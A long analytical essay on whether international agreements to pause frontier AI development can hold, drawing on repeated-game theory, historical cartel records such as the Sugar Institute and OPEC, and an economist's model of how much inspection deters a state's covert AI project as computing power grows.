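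This doubt confines cheating to a limited number of rounds, however long the game is. If the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.5 for cheating, 0 for mutual cheating and −1 for being cheated, and there is a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, the formula in the 1982 paper implies that the players cooperate in the best equilibria whenever more than 73 rounds remain. This holds whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000. David Kreps and colleagues say their limits are loose, so the true endgame may be much shorter. Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well. But the players still cheat in the last rounds, when a breach of an AI agreement would be most dangerous.

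David Kreps and colleagues also considered players who are unsure what the other wants. If each sees a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to successful cheating, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, though they may not. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both cheat throughout. A government that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would prefer mutual cooperation to successful cheating, so an agreement might last longer if Washington and Beijing each thought the other might hold that view.

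Uncertainty about when AI would become decisive may also help. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge. Nobody knows the date, so states have no agreed final round from which to reason backwards. They may lose this protection as the date approaches, particularly if capability tests or public forecasts make the timing clear to everyone.

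Another exception depends on how the game ends. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, found that long games with a known end can support almost any outcome that is better for every player than the worst the others could impose. This works if each round has more than one stable outcome and every player prefers some of them to others. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual cheating. Suppose instead that an AI agreement could end in either a shared settlement worth 8 to each member or a race worth 2, and that neither side could gain by departing alone from the ending it expected. If cheating in the round before led to the race, a cheater would gain 4 (10 instead of 6) and then lose 6, so a member with a discount factor above two thirds would comply. The threat of a race would not deter a member that expected to have won by then.

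### Where firms and states differ

Cartel theory relies on firms being able to retaliate when a partner cheats. The cheated firm loses some sales but keeps its factory, and it can start a price war as soon as it finds out. But a state that discovers its rival already has a decisive strategic advantage may be unable to retaliate at all.

If a successful breakout yields T permanently and a failed one permanently brings back the race, the break-even chance of success is one minus the temptation ratio, as it was for a single choice. With the two-firm profits of 100, 50 and 0, that chance is 50% whether the member's discount factor is 0.6 or 0.99, so the critical discount factor is the wrong test. Patience holds a cartel together when the gains from cheating are brief and the punishment is long, but it doesn't help when the gains are permanent. A patient government might even be more willing than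 an impatient one to spend money now on a covert project that would produce gains in five years.

The critical discount factor also leaves out S, the payoff from being cheated. That omission is reasonable for a firm that loses a month's profit before it can respond, but not for a state that might cheat because it fears losing its independence.

States can also punish in ways that firms cannot. If they find a covert project before it is finished, they can threaten its data centre with sabotage or missiles. In his Nobel Prize lecture, the game theorist Robert Aumann said it was "a big mistake" to call war irrational, since a country may have good reasons to fight even though war hurts it. Suppose a successful breakout is worth 10, compliance is worth 6, and being caught leads to a race worth 2. A project is then worth starting if its chance of success is above 50%. If being caught leads instead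 to an attack worth −10, that chance must be above 80%.

For such a threat to work, the others must also be willing to carry it out. Ivaldi and colleagues treat this as a general condition for sustaining a cartel, and it is harder to meet when the punishment is war between nuclear powers than when it is a few months of low prices. A government unsure whether a hidden data centre would ever produce anything decisive might prefer to wait.

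States have a clear advantage over most cartels because their agreement is legal. Stigler thought the best way to police a cartel was to fix each member's market share and inspect its output, as legal cartels often do. Firms subject to American antitrust law usually have to use a worse method, because fixed shares leave obvious traces in the records. Under an AI treaty, states could openly assign each member an allotment of chips and send inspectors to count them.

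## What have real cartels done when cheating became more profitable?

Most cartels that economists have studied lasted for years, even though members could usually have earned more by cheating. Members often did cheat, but mostly on a small scale, and the others tolerated it or did the same. The danger with AI is that a member could put itself beyond retaliation by cheating, which very few cartel members on record could do.

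### How long cartels last, and what ends them

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compared nine samples of cartels from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the samples, but individual cartels varied widely. Three railroad cartels in the American Midwest lasted less than two years on average, while the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

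Levenstein and Suslow also compiled reasons for the collapse of international cartels from earlier studies by Paul Eckbo, James Griffin and Suslow. A dash means the study did not report that category.

| Study | Cartels | Cheating and disagreement | New competitors or substitutes | Outside shocks, such as war | Technological change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 44% | 26% | 30% | – |
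| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 59% | 41% | – | – |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% | 50% | 9% |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 16% | 42% | – |

Griffin's figures add up to more than 100% because some cartels ended for more than one reason. Antitrust charges ended the remaining 18% of Suslow's cartels.

The column for cheating combines secret price cuts with open disputes over who should get what. Levenstein and Suslow separated the two using detailed histories of 50 cartels in 19 industries. Cheating ended fewer than 10% of these cartels, failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and new competitors ended just over a third. If AI agreements resemble these cartels, a dispute over each member's share of the chips, or a country that never signed, may be a bigger threat than a covert project, at least while AI is far from decisive capability.

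These figures cover only known cartels. Prosecutors assembled some of the samples, and they probably missed many cartels that collapsed within months, which would make the averages too high. They may also have missed cartels that stayed hidden for decades, which would make the averages too low. Firms that expected one another to cheat presumably never formed a cartel, so the record may leave out the cases where the temptation was strongest. The averages also depend heavily on which endings are counted. Suslow's interwar cartels lasted 8.3 years on average, but the 28 that ended before the Second World War could interrupt them averaged 3.7.

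### When the gain from cheating rose

Neither large orders nor economic booms have reliably broken up cartels, although both should make cheating more tempting according to cartel theory. In the one statistical test of large orders that Levenstein and Suslow found in 2006, American export cartels dissolved sooner if a few countries bought most of their exports. But cartels in the 1990s lasted for years while selling citric acid to Coca-Cola and vitamins to Kellogg. Some cartels gave their largest customers a discount, which those customers may have valued because their smaller competitors did not get it.

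The evidence on booms is mixed too. One historian of German cartels before the First World War found that the more successful businessmen grew tired of their cartels' restrictions when prosperity returned. But the American export cartels were more likely to end in downturns their members could predict, which fits the theory that firms cheat when they expect to gain little from future cooperation.

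*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) later examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. It estimated how various factors changed a surviving cartel's risk of breaking up in the following year. It analysed breakups caused by the authorities separately from those that began inside the cartel or with outside competitors.

Levenstein and Suslow found no sign that cartels broke up sooner when the interest rate on short-term US government debt was higher. Higher rates make future profits worth less today, so they should shorten cartels' lives if impatience destroys cartels. However, the risk of breakup was about 3.4 times as high when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments. This estimate rests on few cases, since cartels had such a member in only about 4% of the years studied. A firm close to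 bankruptcy has little reason to care about a price war next year. A government that expected to lose a war or fall from power might likewise care little about the future of an AI agreement.

A change in American antitrust policy provides a better test of what happens when defection becomes more rewarding. In 1993, the Department of Justice began to offer automatic amnesty to the first cartel member that confessed before an investigation started. Applications rose from about one a year to two a month. Confessions of this kind ended 17 of the 81 cartels in the sample. Those 17 had lasted 10.3 years on average, longer than cartels that ended in any other way, so a decade of cooperation evidently did not protect a cartel once the reward for leaving changed. After 1995, the yearly risk of a breakup from within was about four times as high in the main estimate, though closer to twice as high in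 another that was not statistically significant. Tougher prosecution also made it more dangerous to stay, so the reward for confessing can explain only part of the increase.

While under indictment over a vitamins cartel, the French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc gave evidence about another of its cartels in return for a lighter sentence. That cartel, in the animal-feed additive methionine, no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not report its cartel in methylglucamine, which was still profitable and whose two members controlled the whole world market.

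Cheating was the main cause of collapse in only six of the 81 cartels. This count understates how common it was, because the authorities broke up 49 others before anyone could see how they would have ended. Of the 13 that collapsed before any authority stepped in, cheating ended six and outside competitors ended seven. If confessing to the authorities also counts as defection, a member's defection ended 23 of the 81.

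A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members that sold less than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a company that had sold too much by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such a scheme had about one seventh the risk of breaking up from within that cartels without one had. Cartels that had retaliated against a cheat had about four times the risk of those that had not, though retaliation may not have caused the difference, because troubled cartels have more cheating to punish. Compensation would be harder for AI, because a state that trained too powerful a model could share the results but could not unlearn them.

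### The Sugar Institute

The best inside account of a cartel comes from the Sugar Institute, founded in December 1927 by 14 firms that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States. Louis Placé, a vice president at one of the firms, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on the Institute's meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, used these notes to study how the firms dealt with cheating.

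The Institute made secret discounts easier to detect by requiring every refiner to publish its prices and offer all customers the same terms. It did not fix prices or divide up the market. The firms had long matched one another's public price cuts within minutes, before customers had placed their orders, so only a secret cut could win business. A refiner could hide one in many ways, such as selling good sugar as water-damaged or letting a favoured customer pay late. The Institute therefore made members report every sale of damaged sugar and banned special credit terms. It also sent out investigators and audited stocks.

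These rules were expensive. The Institute refused to let large buyers in Buffalo take deliveries by barge, even at the higher rail rate, because barges offered too many ways to hide a discount. But the rules seem to have worked. The refiners' profit margin rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds, which more than doubled it as a share of the price.

Members still cheated. One refiner overpaid truckers, who then did a few hours of free work for certain customers. Another sold sugar through a dummy company to a broker that the Institute had banned. When the refiners learned of such a case, they discussed it at their weekly meeting. The accused firm usually confessed, offered an excuse or blamed its broker, then stopped cheating, and the others took no further action.

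If a firm kept cheating or broke a rule openly, the others usually did exactly the same. When one cut its rail charges to the cheaper barge rate, its rivals cut theirs by the same amount. Firms threatened to abandon the rules only where cheating was widespread. In June 1929, an investigator reported that the Institute's code was "dead in the water" in Texas, and a Californian refiner threatened to ask for its suspension there.

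Genesove and Mullin give several reasons for this restraint. An apparent breach was often a mistake. An investigator once produced an invoice that seemed to prove an illegal sale, but Placé examined it and concluded it was only part of the firm's bookkeeping. Brokers earned a commission on every sale, so they had their own reasons to offer secret discounts. It would also have been hard to make brokers follow the rules one day, ignore them the next and then follow them again. The refiners would rather let some cheating go than start a price war over a misunderstanding.

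Cartel members could be patient because a hidden discount lost them only a few sales. Members of an AI agreement could be equally patient about a slightly oversized training run while AI was still far from decisive capability. Near that point, waiting a few weeks to establish the facts might use up most of the time they had to respond.

The Sugar Institute lasted until 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal. By then, outsiders had taken some of the market. Imported refined sugar rose from less than 0.5% of American consumption before the Institute existed to almost 15% by 1933.

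Some cartels went further and sold everything through a joint agency, so members could not offer secret discounts. This is the closest commercial equivalent of an authority that does all frontier AI development. Cartels in seven of the 19 industries in Levenstein and Suslow's case histories used a joint agency, and most of them were among the more successful cartels. A single organisation is also easier to inspect. In a companion chapter, *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, Genesove and Mullin point out that a company's head office has more power to audit its divisions than a trade association has to audit its members. But firms that sell through a joint agency keep their factories, just as states in a joint laboratory might keep chips and engineers.

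### When the members are governments

OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, sets production quotas that no court can force its member governments to follow. Members have often exceeded their quotas, yet the organisation has existed since 1960. Levenstein and Suslow left OPEC and other state-run cartels out of both studies because governments also want political influence and economic stability, and have means of enforcement that firms lack. OPEC's long life is weak evidence that its members follow their quotas, because a government may stay in for the influence while ignoring its production limit.

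Saudi Arabia has helped hold OPEC together by cutting its own output when demand was weak, and has been able to punish other members by raising it. An AI agreement might similarly rely on one member with enough idle chips to resume development quickly if another cheated, but that member would also be the best placed to break out.

Overproduction also does limited damage. Every extra barrel lowers the price a little for everyone, but the other producers can pump more the following month. OPEC shows that governments can tolerate a lot of cheating when no single breach is decisive, whereas a successful AI breakout would be.

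Governments have also strengthened cartels among their own firms. Japanese export cartels, which the state actively supported, lasted ten years on average, the longest of the nine samples. The government had authority over the member firms and could help enforce their agreements, which no institution could easily do for the United States and China.

### When nobody could retaliate

The closest case to a breakout involved bromine, a chemical used in medicines. Dow Chemical, an American company, had agreed with a German cartel on which regions each would supply. Normally, a firm that broke the agreement paid the others compensation. Then war stopped the Germans from exporting. Dow realised they could no longer punish it and promptly began selling in the regions reserved for them.

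Dow's behaviour supports the idea that cartel members comply partly because they fear retaliation and may cheat as soon as that fear disappears. However, the war had stopped Dow's partners from retaliating, and only while it lasted. In an AI breakout, the cheating itself would remove the threat of punishment, perhaps permanently.

Few cartels seem to have collapsed because of new technology. Griffin names four such cases among his 54 cartels, in rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate, although his percentage implies five. Monsanto competed successfully against the methionine cartel with a new liquid version of the product, but it was an outsider and had no agreement to break. Neither of Levenstein and Suslow's studies describes a member that secretly developed a technology to gain a lasting lead over its partners.

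Such cases may be rare because firms that compete through research are less likely to form cartels. George Symeonidis, an economist whose work Levenstein and Suslow review, found that British firms colluded less often in industries that spent heavily on research and advertising. A negotiated AI monopoly would be the kind of agreement that firms in such industries seem to have avoided.

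## How much monitoring would deter a breakout, and for how long?

In Li Gan's model of an AI agreement, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter it. Maintaining that chance becomes more expensive as the agreement ages, and after about 19 months it costs the members more than the agreement is worth to them. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose the payoffs behind both numbers for illustration, so the model is mainly useful for showing what makes monitoring sufficient and what makes it unaffordable.

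### The game

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. They consider stopping all capability research for 36 months while continuing research on safety. The game covers a single review of the agreement and has four steps:

1. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays η × m in advance, where η is the cost of one unit of monitoring.
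3. Each country decides whether to pause or secretly advance, without seeing what the other has decided.
4. If only one of them advances, monitoring exposes it at an average rate of m findings per month. If a finding comes within the response window, w, the other country can restart its own development.

A restart brings back the open race, so both countries get R. If no finding comes in time, the violator gets T and the country that waited gets S.

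Gan builds the four payoffs from simpler parts. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and sole control over the outcome is worth another 4. The countries split control equally if both comply or both race. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all of this value is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives:

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
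- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Because R is larger than S, a country that discovers a breach in time does better by restarting than by waiting. Its threat to restart is therefore believable, but it would not be if a race were dangerous enough.

### The chance of detection that deters

If findings arrive at a constant rate, the chance that a covert project stays hidden for the whole response window is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay as long as this chance is no higher than the break-even chance of success, (C − R)/(T − R). Taking logarithms of both gives the deterrence condition:

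m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

The price of monitoring drops out because each country has already paid it, whether or not it cheats.

With Gan's payoffs, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The response window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a covert project, but they would have a 32% chance of finding it within the 12-month window, which is enough to make cheating worth no more than complying.

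This 32% is the temptation ratio, 0.7/2.2. The same ratio sets the minimum patience a cartel member needs to keep to the agreement and, in Gan's game, the minimum chance of timely detection needed to deter a breakout.

A government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To have a 90% chance of stopping it, members would need six times as much monitoring, enough to find a covert project in about five months on average.

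Gan also uses a single rate, but real monitoring would combine several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on checking rules for large-scale AI, points out that a violator will choose whichever route inspectors watch least well, so the chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest part of the system. Suppose inspectors had a 91% chance of finding a breach within 12 months at a declared data centre, but only a 21% chance at a hidden site. The violator would build a hidden site, because a 21% chance of detection is too low to deter it.

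### What members will pay

Each country accepts monitoring only if cooperation still beats the race after it has paid the bill. This requires C − ηm ≥ R, which puts a ceiling on monitoring:

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to its members than the race, so they will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings per month. At the start of the pause, that rate would give a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. The members would reject the monitoring needed for a 90% chance, even if inspectors knew how to carry it out.

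An agreement can work only if the monitoring needed for deterrence is no more than the members will pay for. Putting the two conditions together gives the shortest workable response window, which Gan calls the critical window:

w ≥ ηξ/(C − R) = 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.89 months.

The initial 12-month window passes this test, but monitoring uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating. If the window shrinks below 6.89 months, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than accept as much as that would take.

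### Why the window shrinks

For the follower, the response window is the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart. The 12-month starting figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which put the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group thinks much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halted leader would produce nothing new to copy.

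Gan turns this into a simple formula. Let G be the capability gap, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the share of the gap that it closes by copying each month. If a stays constant, the catch-up time is

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

Copying is fast while the gap is wide and slows as the gap closes. In Gan's full model, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but the follower's own research has to supply most of it near the end, so closing a six-month lead takes 12 months.

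While both countries comply, the gap stays the same, but both keep accumulating chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years of perfect compliance, the follower would have 16 times as much computing power, so its research could run four times as fast once it cheated.

| Months of compliance | Response window (months) | Average time to a finding that deterrence allows (months) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
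|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

The value of racing stays at 1.0 throughout. The window reaches the critical 6.89 months in month 18.9, and after that the members would no longer agree to the monitoring they need. A rule that was good enough at the start can also fail later. If the follower cheats in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors have met a one-year detection standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

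In this version of the model, winning does not become more attractive over time, and the temptation ratio stays at 0.32 throughout. Cooperation fails only because a covert project comes to need less time, which was the second of the four premises behind the claim that defection is more advantageous near decisive capability.

The last workable date depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9, whereas doubling the length of the takeoff to 36 months would hardly change it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes the six-month figure from the growth in computing power used to train machine-learning models since the early 2010s. The supply of chips has recently grown more slowly. In October 2026, *Data Insights*, a series from the AI trends research group Epoch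 AI, reported that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. A slower build-up would give an agreement more time, but the window would still shrink. The AI Futures Project also worries about chips that accumulate under an agreement, calling them "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

The closing date also depends on the assumption that the follower wins once it passes the leader's frozen AI. If winning instead meant reaching the top of the capability scale first, this follower's breakout would not be decisive, because the leader would still get there first.

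Even if an early lead could be decisive, the follower might need time to use it, for example to build weapons. Suppose that takes seven months, during which the leader could still restart and recover its position. The response window would then be the catch-up time plus seven months, so it could never fall below 6.89 months. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, deterrence would remain affordable for the whole pause, so a small change in what counts as winning can remove the closing date.

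### Cheaper monitoring, slower responses and false alarms

No government has estimated the cost of monitoring a frontier AI pause, so Gan tries half and double the baseline cost. The table also shows the results if the leader needs one or two months to restart after a finding.

| Unit cost of monitoring (η) | Critical window (months) | Last workable month, immediate restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
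|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 3.45 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| 27 | 6.89 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| 54 | 13.79 | never | never | never |

At half the cost, the agreement works until month 31.8, when so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader's scheduled restart would come before the follower could catch up. At double the cost, the two countries never sign. Even at the baseline cost, a two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement by eight months, so a country that wanted the agreement to last would have a reason to keep its laboratories ready to resume. Making the pause less dangerous would also help, and Gan finds that matched safety research could extend cooperation to month 25.5.

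The model assumes that every finding is true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists ambiguous findings among the challenges that any inspection system would face, though it suggests they may be manageable. Under Gan's payoffs, a 10% chance that a false alarm restarts the race, whether or not anyone has cheated, would lower the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.35.

A false alarm would also ruin a covert project, so deterrence still requires a 32% chance of a genuine finding. But the agreement is now worth only 1.35 more than the race, so the members will fund less monitoring. The critical window rises to 7.7 months, which ends cooperation around month 16 instead of month 19. Occasional false alarms would shorten this agreement without destroying it, as long as both sides still preferred to sign.

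### Rivals that are closer to equal

Gan calculates that, without copying, the baseline follower's research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of its computing power. A follower that did more of its own research would catch up sooner, because progress from that research, unlike progress from copying, would not slow as the gap closed.

Gan tests this by keeping the six-month lag and replacing copying with the follower's own research. If copying supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, the last workable month drops from 18.9 to 8.0. If copying supplies 41%, the last workable month is 2.5. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader, and copies nothing would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the baseline follower, and the two countries would refuse to pay for that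 much monitoring.

Cheaper monitoring could determine whether rivals this close sign any agreement. At half the baseline cost, the critical window is 3.45 months, so a 4.4-month window would be long enough for an agreement to begin. By Gan's formula, the window would fall below the critical length after only about five months.

If the two countries have equally capable AI, a violator moves ahead on the first day, and no amount of monitoring can find it before then. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. Let Δ be that lead, measured in months of progress at full speed from the start of the takeoff. After d months of compliance, the response window is

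(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)],

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, about 5.8%. At this rate, research capacity doubles in 12 months. If a 12-month lead is decisive, then after a year of compliance the window is ln(1 + 1 × 0.5)/0.058, or about 7 months. The violator can do 12 months' worth of early takeoff research in seven because it has accumulated more chips.

| Lead that would be decisive, between equals | Response window at the start (months) | Window after 24 months | Last workable month |
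|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 1.7 | never |
| 9 months | 9 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18 | 6.5 | 22.8 |

An agreement between equals therefore depends heavily on how large a lead they think would be decisive. Governments that feared a six-month lead was enough would never sign, while governments that thought a violator had to complete the whole 18-month takeoff could cooperate for nearly two years. If computing power doubled every nine months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for new capacity, cooperation in the 12-month case would last until about month 17 under the same formula, instead of month 12.4.

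The leader might also be the one that cheats. Gan's baseline fixes the response window for a breakout by the leader at 12 months, even though the leader accumulates chips too. If that window also shrinks, and the leader needs only 12 months of full-speed progress to win decisively, cooperation ends in month 12.4 because the follower runs out of time to respond.

A large lead does not necessarily make an agreement safer, because it may leave the follower with less to gain from complying. The baseline gives each country half of the control after a race or a completed pause. If the leader expects 55%, the follower's share falls to 45%, but a successful breakout would still give it full control. The chance of detection needed to deter a breakout rises from 32% to 38%, and cooperation ends in month 10.8. If the leader's share is 60%, cooperation ends in month 2.9. If a generous settlement leaves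 the leader with only 45%, the follower has more to lose by cheating, and the agreement lasts until month 25.7.

### When the prize grows

Gan holds the value of control constant during the pause. The new calculation below, which is not Gan's own, puts larger values into Gan's payoff formulas to see what happens if the value of control rises as AI nears decisive capability. It keeps every other input at its baseline value and estimates the dates from Gan's catch-up times.

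If Z is the value of sole control, then:

- C = 0.9 × (1 + Z/2) − 0.2
- T = 0.8 × (1 + Z) − 0.8
- R = 0.6 × (1 + Z/2) − 0.8

| Value of sole control (Z) | C | T | R | Chance of detection needed | Critical window (months) | Last workable month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32% | 6.9 | 19 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 50% | 8.9 | 11 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 54% | 8.7 | 12 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 5.8 | 62% | 6.7 | 20 |

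In this calculation, a bigger prize always makes cheating more tempting. The chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 32% to 62% as the prize grows, though it would never exceed 70% however large the prize became. A bigger prize doesn't always make the agreement fail sooner, however. The last month in which the agreement is workable falls from month 19 to month 11 as the prize doubles from 4 to 8, then rises to month 20 when the prize reaches 20.

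This happens because a bigger prize also makes the members willing to pay for more monitoring. When Z rises from 4 to 8, the monitoring needed for a given window grows by 81%, but the amount the members will pay for grows by only 40%. When Z rises from 8 to 20, the monitoring needed grows by another 39%, while the amount they will pay for grows by 86%. With enough at stake, two governments might accept inspections they would otherwise consider far too expensive.

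That result assumes that members can always buy faster detection at the same price, but hidden data centres may be difficult to find on any budget. Suppose monitoring could never produce more than 0.056 findings per month, the most that members would pay for in the baseline. The shortest workable window would then be about 12.5 months for a prize worth 8, 13.9 months for a prize worth 10 and 17.3 months for a prize worth 20. All three exceed the 12 months available at the start, so the agreement would fail at once.

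The other crucial assumption is that members who comply will eventually share the bigger prize. In Gan's formulas, each of them gets half the value of control, so C grows with T. A government might value dominating its rival highly but place no extra value on a shared outcome. If sole control were worth 8 to that government but sharing were still worth 2 to each country, T would rise to 6.4 while C and R stayed at 2.5 and 1.0. The chance of detection needed to deter a breakout would rise to 72%, and the critical window would lengthen to 23 months.

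Much less than this would prevent an agreement. With C and R at their baseline values, the two countries could not sign if T rose from 3.2 to above about 3.9.

### Looking beyond one review

The game treats each review separately and values compliance as if the pause will last until its planned end. Yet the baseline results imply that the members will stop cooperating after month 18.9. If they foresee this, they should value the agreement at less than 2.5 from the beginning, much as firms that know which period is their last may stop colluding before they reach it.

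Suppose the members think the agreement might later collapse into a race even if they comply today, while a successful breakout now would still bring the full 3.2. If they put the chance of collapse above about 16%, the value of complying falls below 2.26, and deterrence requires more monitoring than they will pay for, even with the full 12-month window. An agreement that seems able to last 19 months could therefore fail to start because its members doubt it will last.

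Repeated reviews could also make cooperation easier. Gan notes that members who expect to renew an agreement have a longer future to protect and might reduce the cost of monitoring or change the terms between reviews. The model does not show which effect would be stronger. It also leaves out discounting and the chance of a catastrophe before the end of the review. Both would make a late finding matter less to the violator, so including them would make the last workable date earlier.

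Even within the workable dates, the countries may not cooperate, because in this game no amount of monitoring makes compliance the best response to a partner that is already cheating.

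## Does a faster takeoff make the agreement more fragile?

A faster takeoff usually makes the agreement more fragile, because a covert project gets further before inspectors and governments can react. But it also shortens the period in which members are most tempted to break out. And an authority with far more computing power than any covert project could resume development late and still finish first. The net effect depends mostly on the size of that advantage and on whether the authority stops near decisive capability or continues past it.

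### What speeds up and what doesn't

A takeoff speeds up AI research, including research in a covert project, much more than it speeds up efforts to stop such a project. AI might help analysts sort satellite images, but inspectors would still have to visit buildings, and heads of government would still have to decide whether to end a treaty or risk a war. Suppose the other members need nine months from the start of a breach to find it and restart their own development. If the covert project needed three years to complete a takeoff, they would restart with 27 months left. If it needed only three months, they would restart six months after it had finished.

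A faster takeoff makes less difference if cheating requires long preparation. Before a member can exploit a fast takeoff, it has to hide chips, supply them with electricity and recruit staff, and better AI may not speed up construction much. If an 18-month and a three-month covert project each need 18 months of preparation, and inspectors are as likely to detect the preparation each month as the project itself, the chances of staying hidden fall from the earlier 47% and 88% to 22% and 42%. The faster takeoff still helps the violator, but both chances are below the 50% at which cheating becomes worthwhile with the payoffs used earlier.

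A fast takeoff may also catch the other side unprepared. According to Delaney, China may not see a takeoff coming if it is too fast, while a slow one may let China keep up and prevent the United States from ever gaining a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, unless a large algorithmic breakthrough caused a sudden jump. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might misread what they saw.

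Members that comply with an agreement have stopped their own AI development, so they can't keep up with a violator during a slow takeoff, as the rivals in Delaney's open race can. But a slow takeoff does give them more time to notice a violator.

### A race against a covert project

Simple arithmetic shows how far extra computing power protects an authority that has stopped. (The example is this text's own, not a published result.) The authority and a covert project start from the same point. The authority would need T months of work to finish the takeoff. It works k times as fast as the covert project, which therefore needs kT months. The authority stands still until the members discover the breach and restart it, which takes D months in all. It then finishes in month D + T, and it arrives first if D + T is less than kT, or

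D < (k − 1)T.

The table compares two advantages in research speed, k = 4 and k = 14. An authority with 200 times the computing power would have an advantage of roughly 14 if, as Gan assumes, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. The chance of finishing first is calculated using an average detection lag of 24 months and a further three months to restart.

| Time the authority needs (T) | Margin, k = 14 (months) | Covert project finishes first, k = 14 | Margin, k = 4 (months) | Covert project finishes first, k = 4 |
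|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 234 | under 0.1% | 54 | 12% |
| 3 months | 39 | 22% | 9 | 78% |
| Two weeks | 6.5 | 86% | 1.5 | 100% |

A faster takeoff shrinks the margin proportionally, so in this sense it always makes the agreement more fragile. But a large enough advantage in computing power can offset a much faster takeoff. If cheating is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 50%, a member facing an authority 14 times as fast would be tempted only if the authority could complete the takeoff in less than about six and a half weeks. If the authority were four times as fast, the limit would be about six and a half months. If it were only twice as fast, cheating would be worthwhile even if the takeoff lasted 18 months.

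With k = 1, there is no margin at any takeoff speed. A member whose hidden programme works as fast as the authority is ahead from the first day, and the authority cannot overtake it by restarting.

T is the time left in the takeoff when the authority paused, which may be much less than the length of the whole takeoff. An authority that paused halfway up the capability scale in Gan's 18-month takeoff, with about three months of work left, would have a margin of 39 months, rather than the 234 months calculated from the whole takeoff. For breakout, pausing late in a slow takeoff is much like pausing at the start of a fast one.

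The formula assumes constant speeds, although research would accelerate during a takeoff. If the acceleration comes only from better AI, the result doesn't change, because both programmes get the same boost when they reach the same capability and the covert project still takes k times as long. Growth in computing power, however, would shrink the margins. If research capacity doubled every 12 months on both sides, as Gan assumes, the margins for k = 14 would fall from 234, 39 and 6.5 months to about 56, 21 and 5.6. This case is pessimistic because a covert project would have to keep adding hidden chips as quickly as everyone else added declared ones.

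The formula also leaves out leaked algorithms. If stolen methods let the covert project work twice as fast, k would fall from 14 to 7, and the margin in a three-month takeoff would shrink from 39 months to 18. Such theft seems realistic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if American companies soon trained an AI able to replace their researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A member that stole the authority's finished model wouldn't need a takeoff of its own. It would still be second, but it might be close enough behind to stop the authority from enforcing anything.

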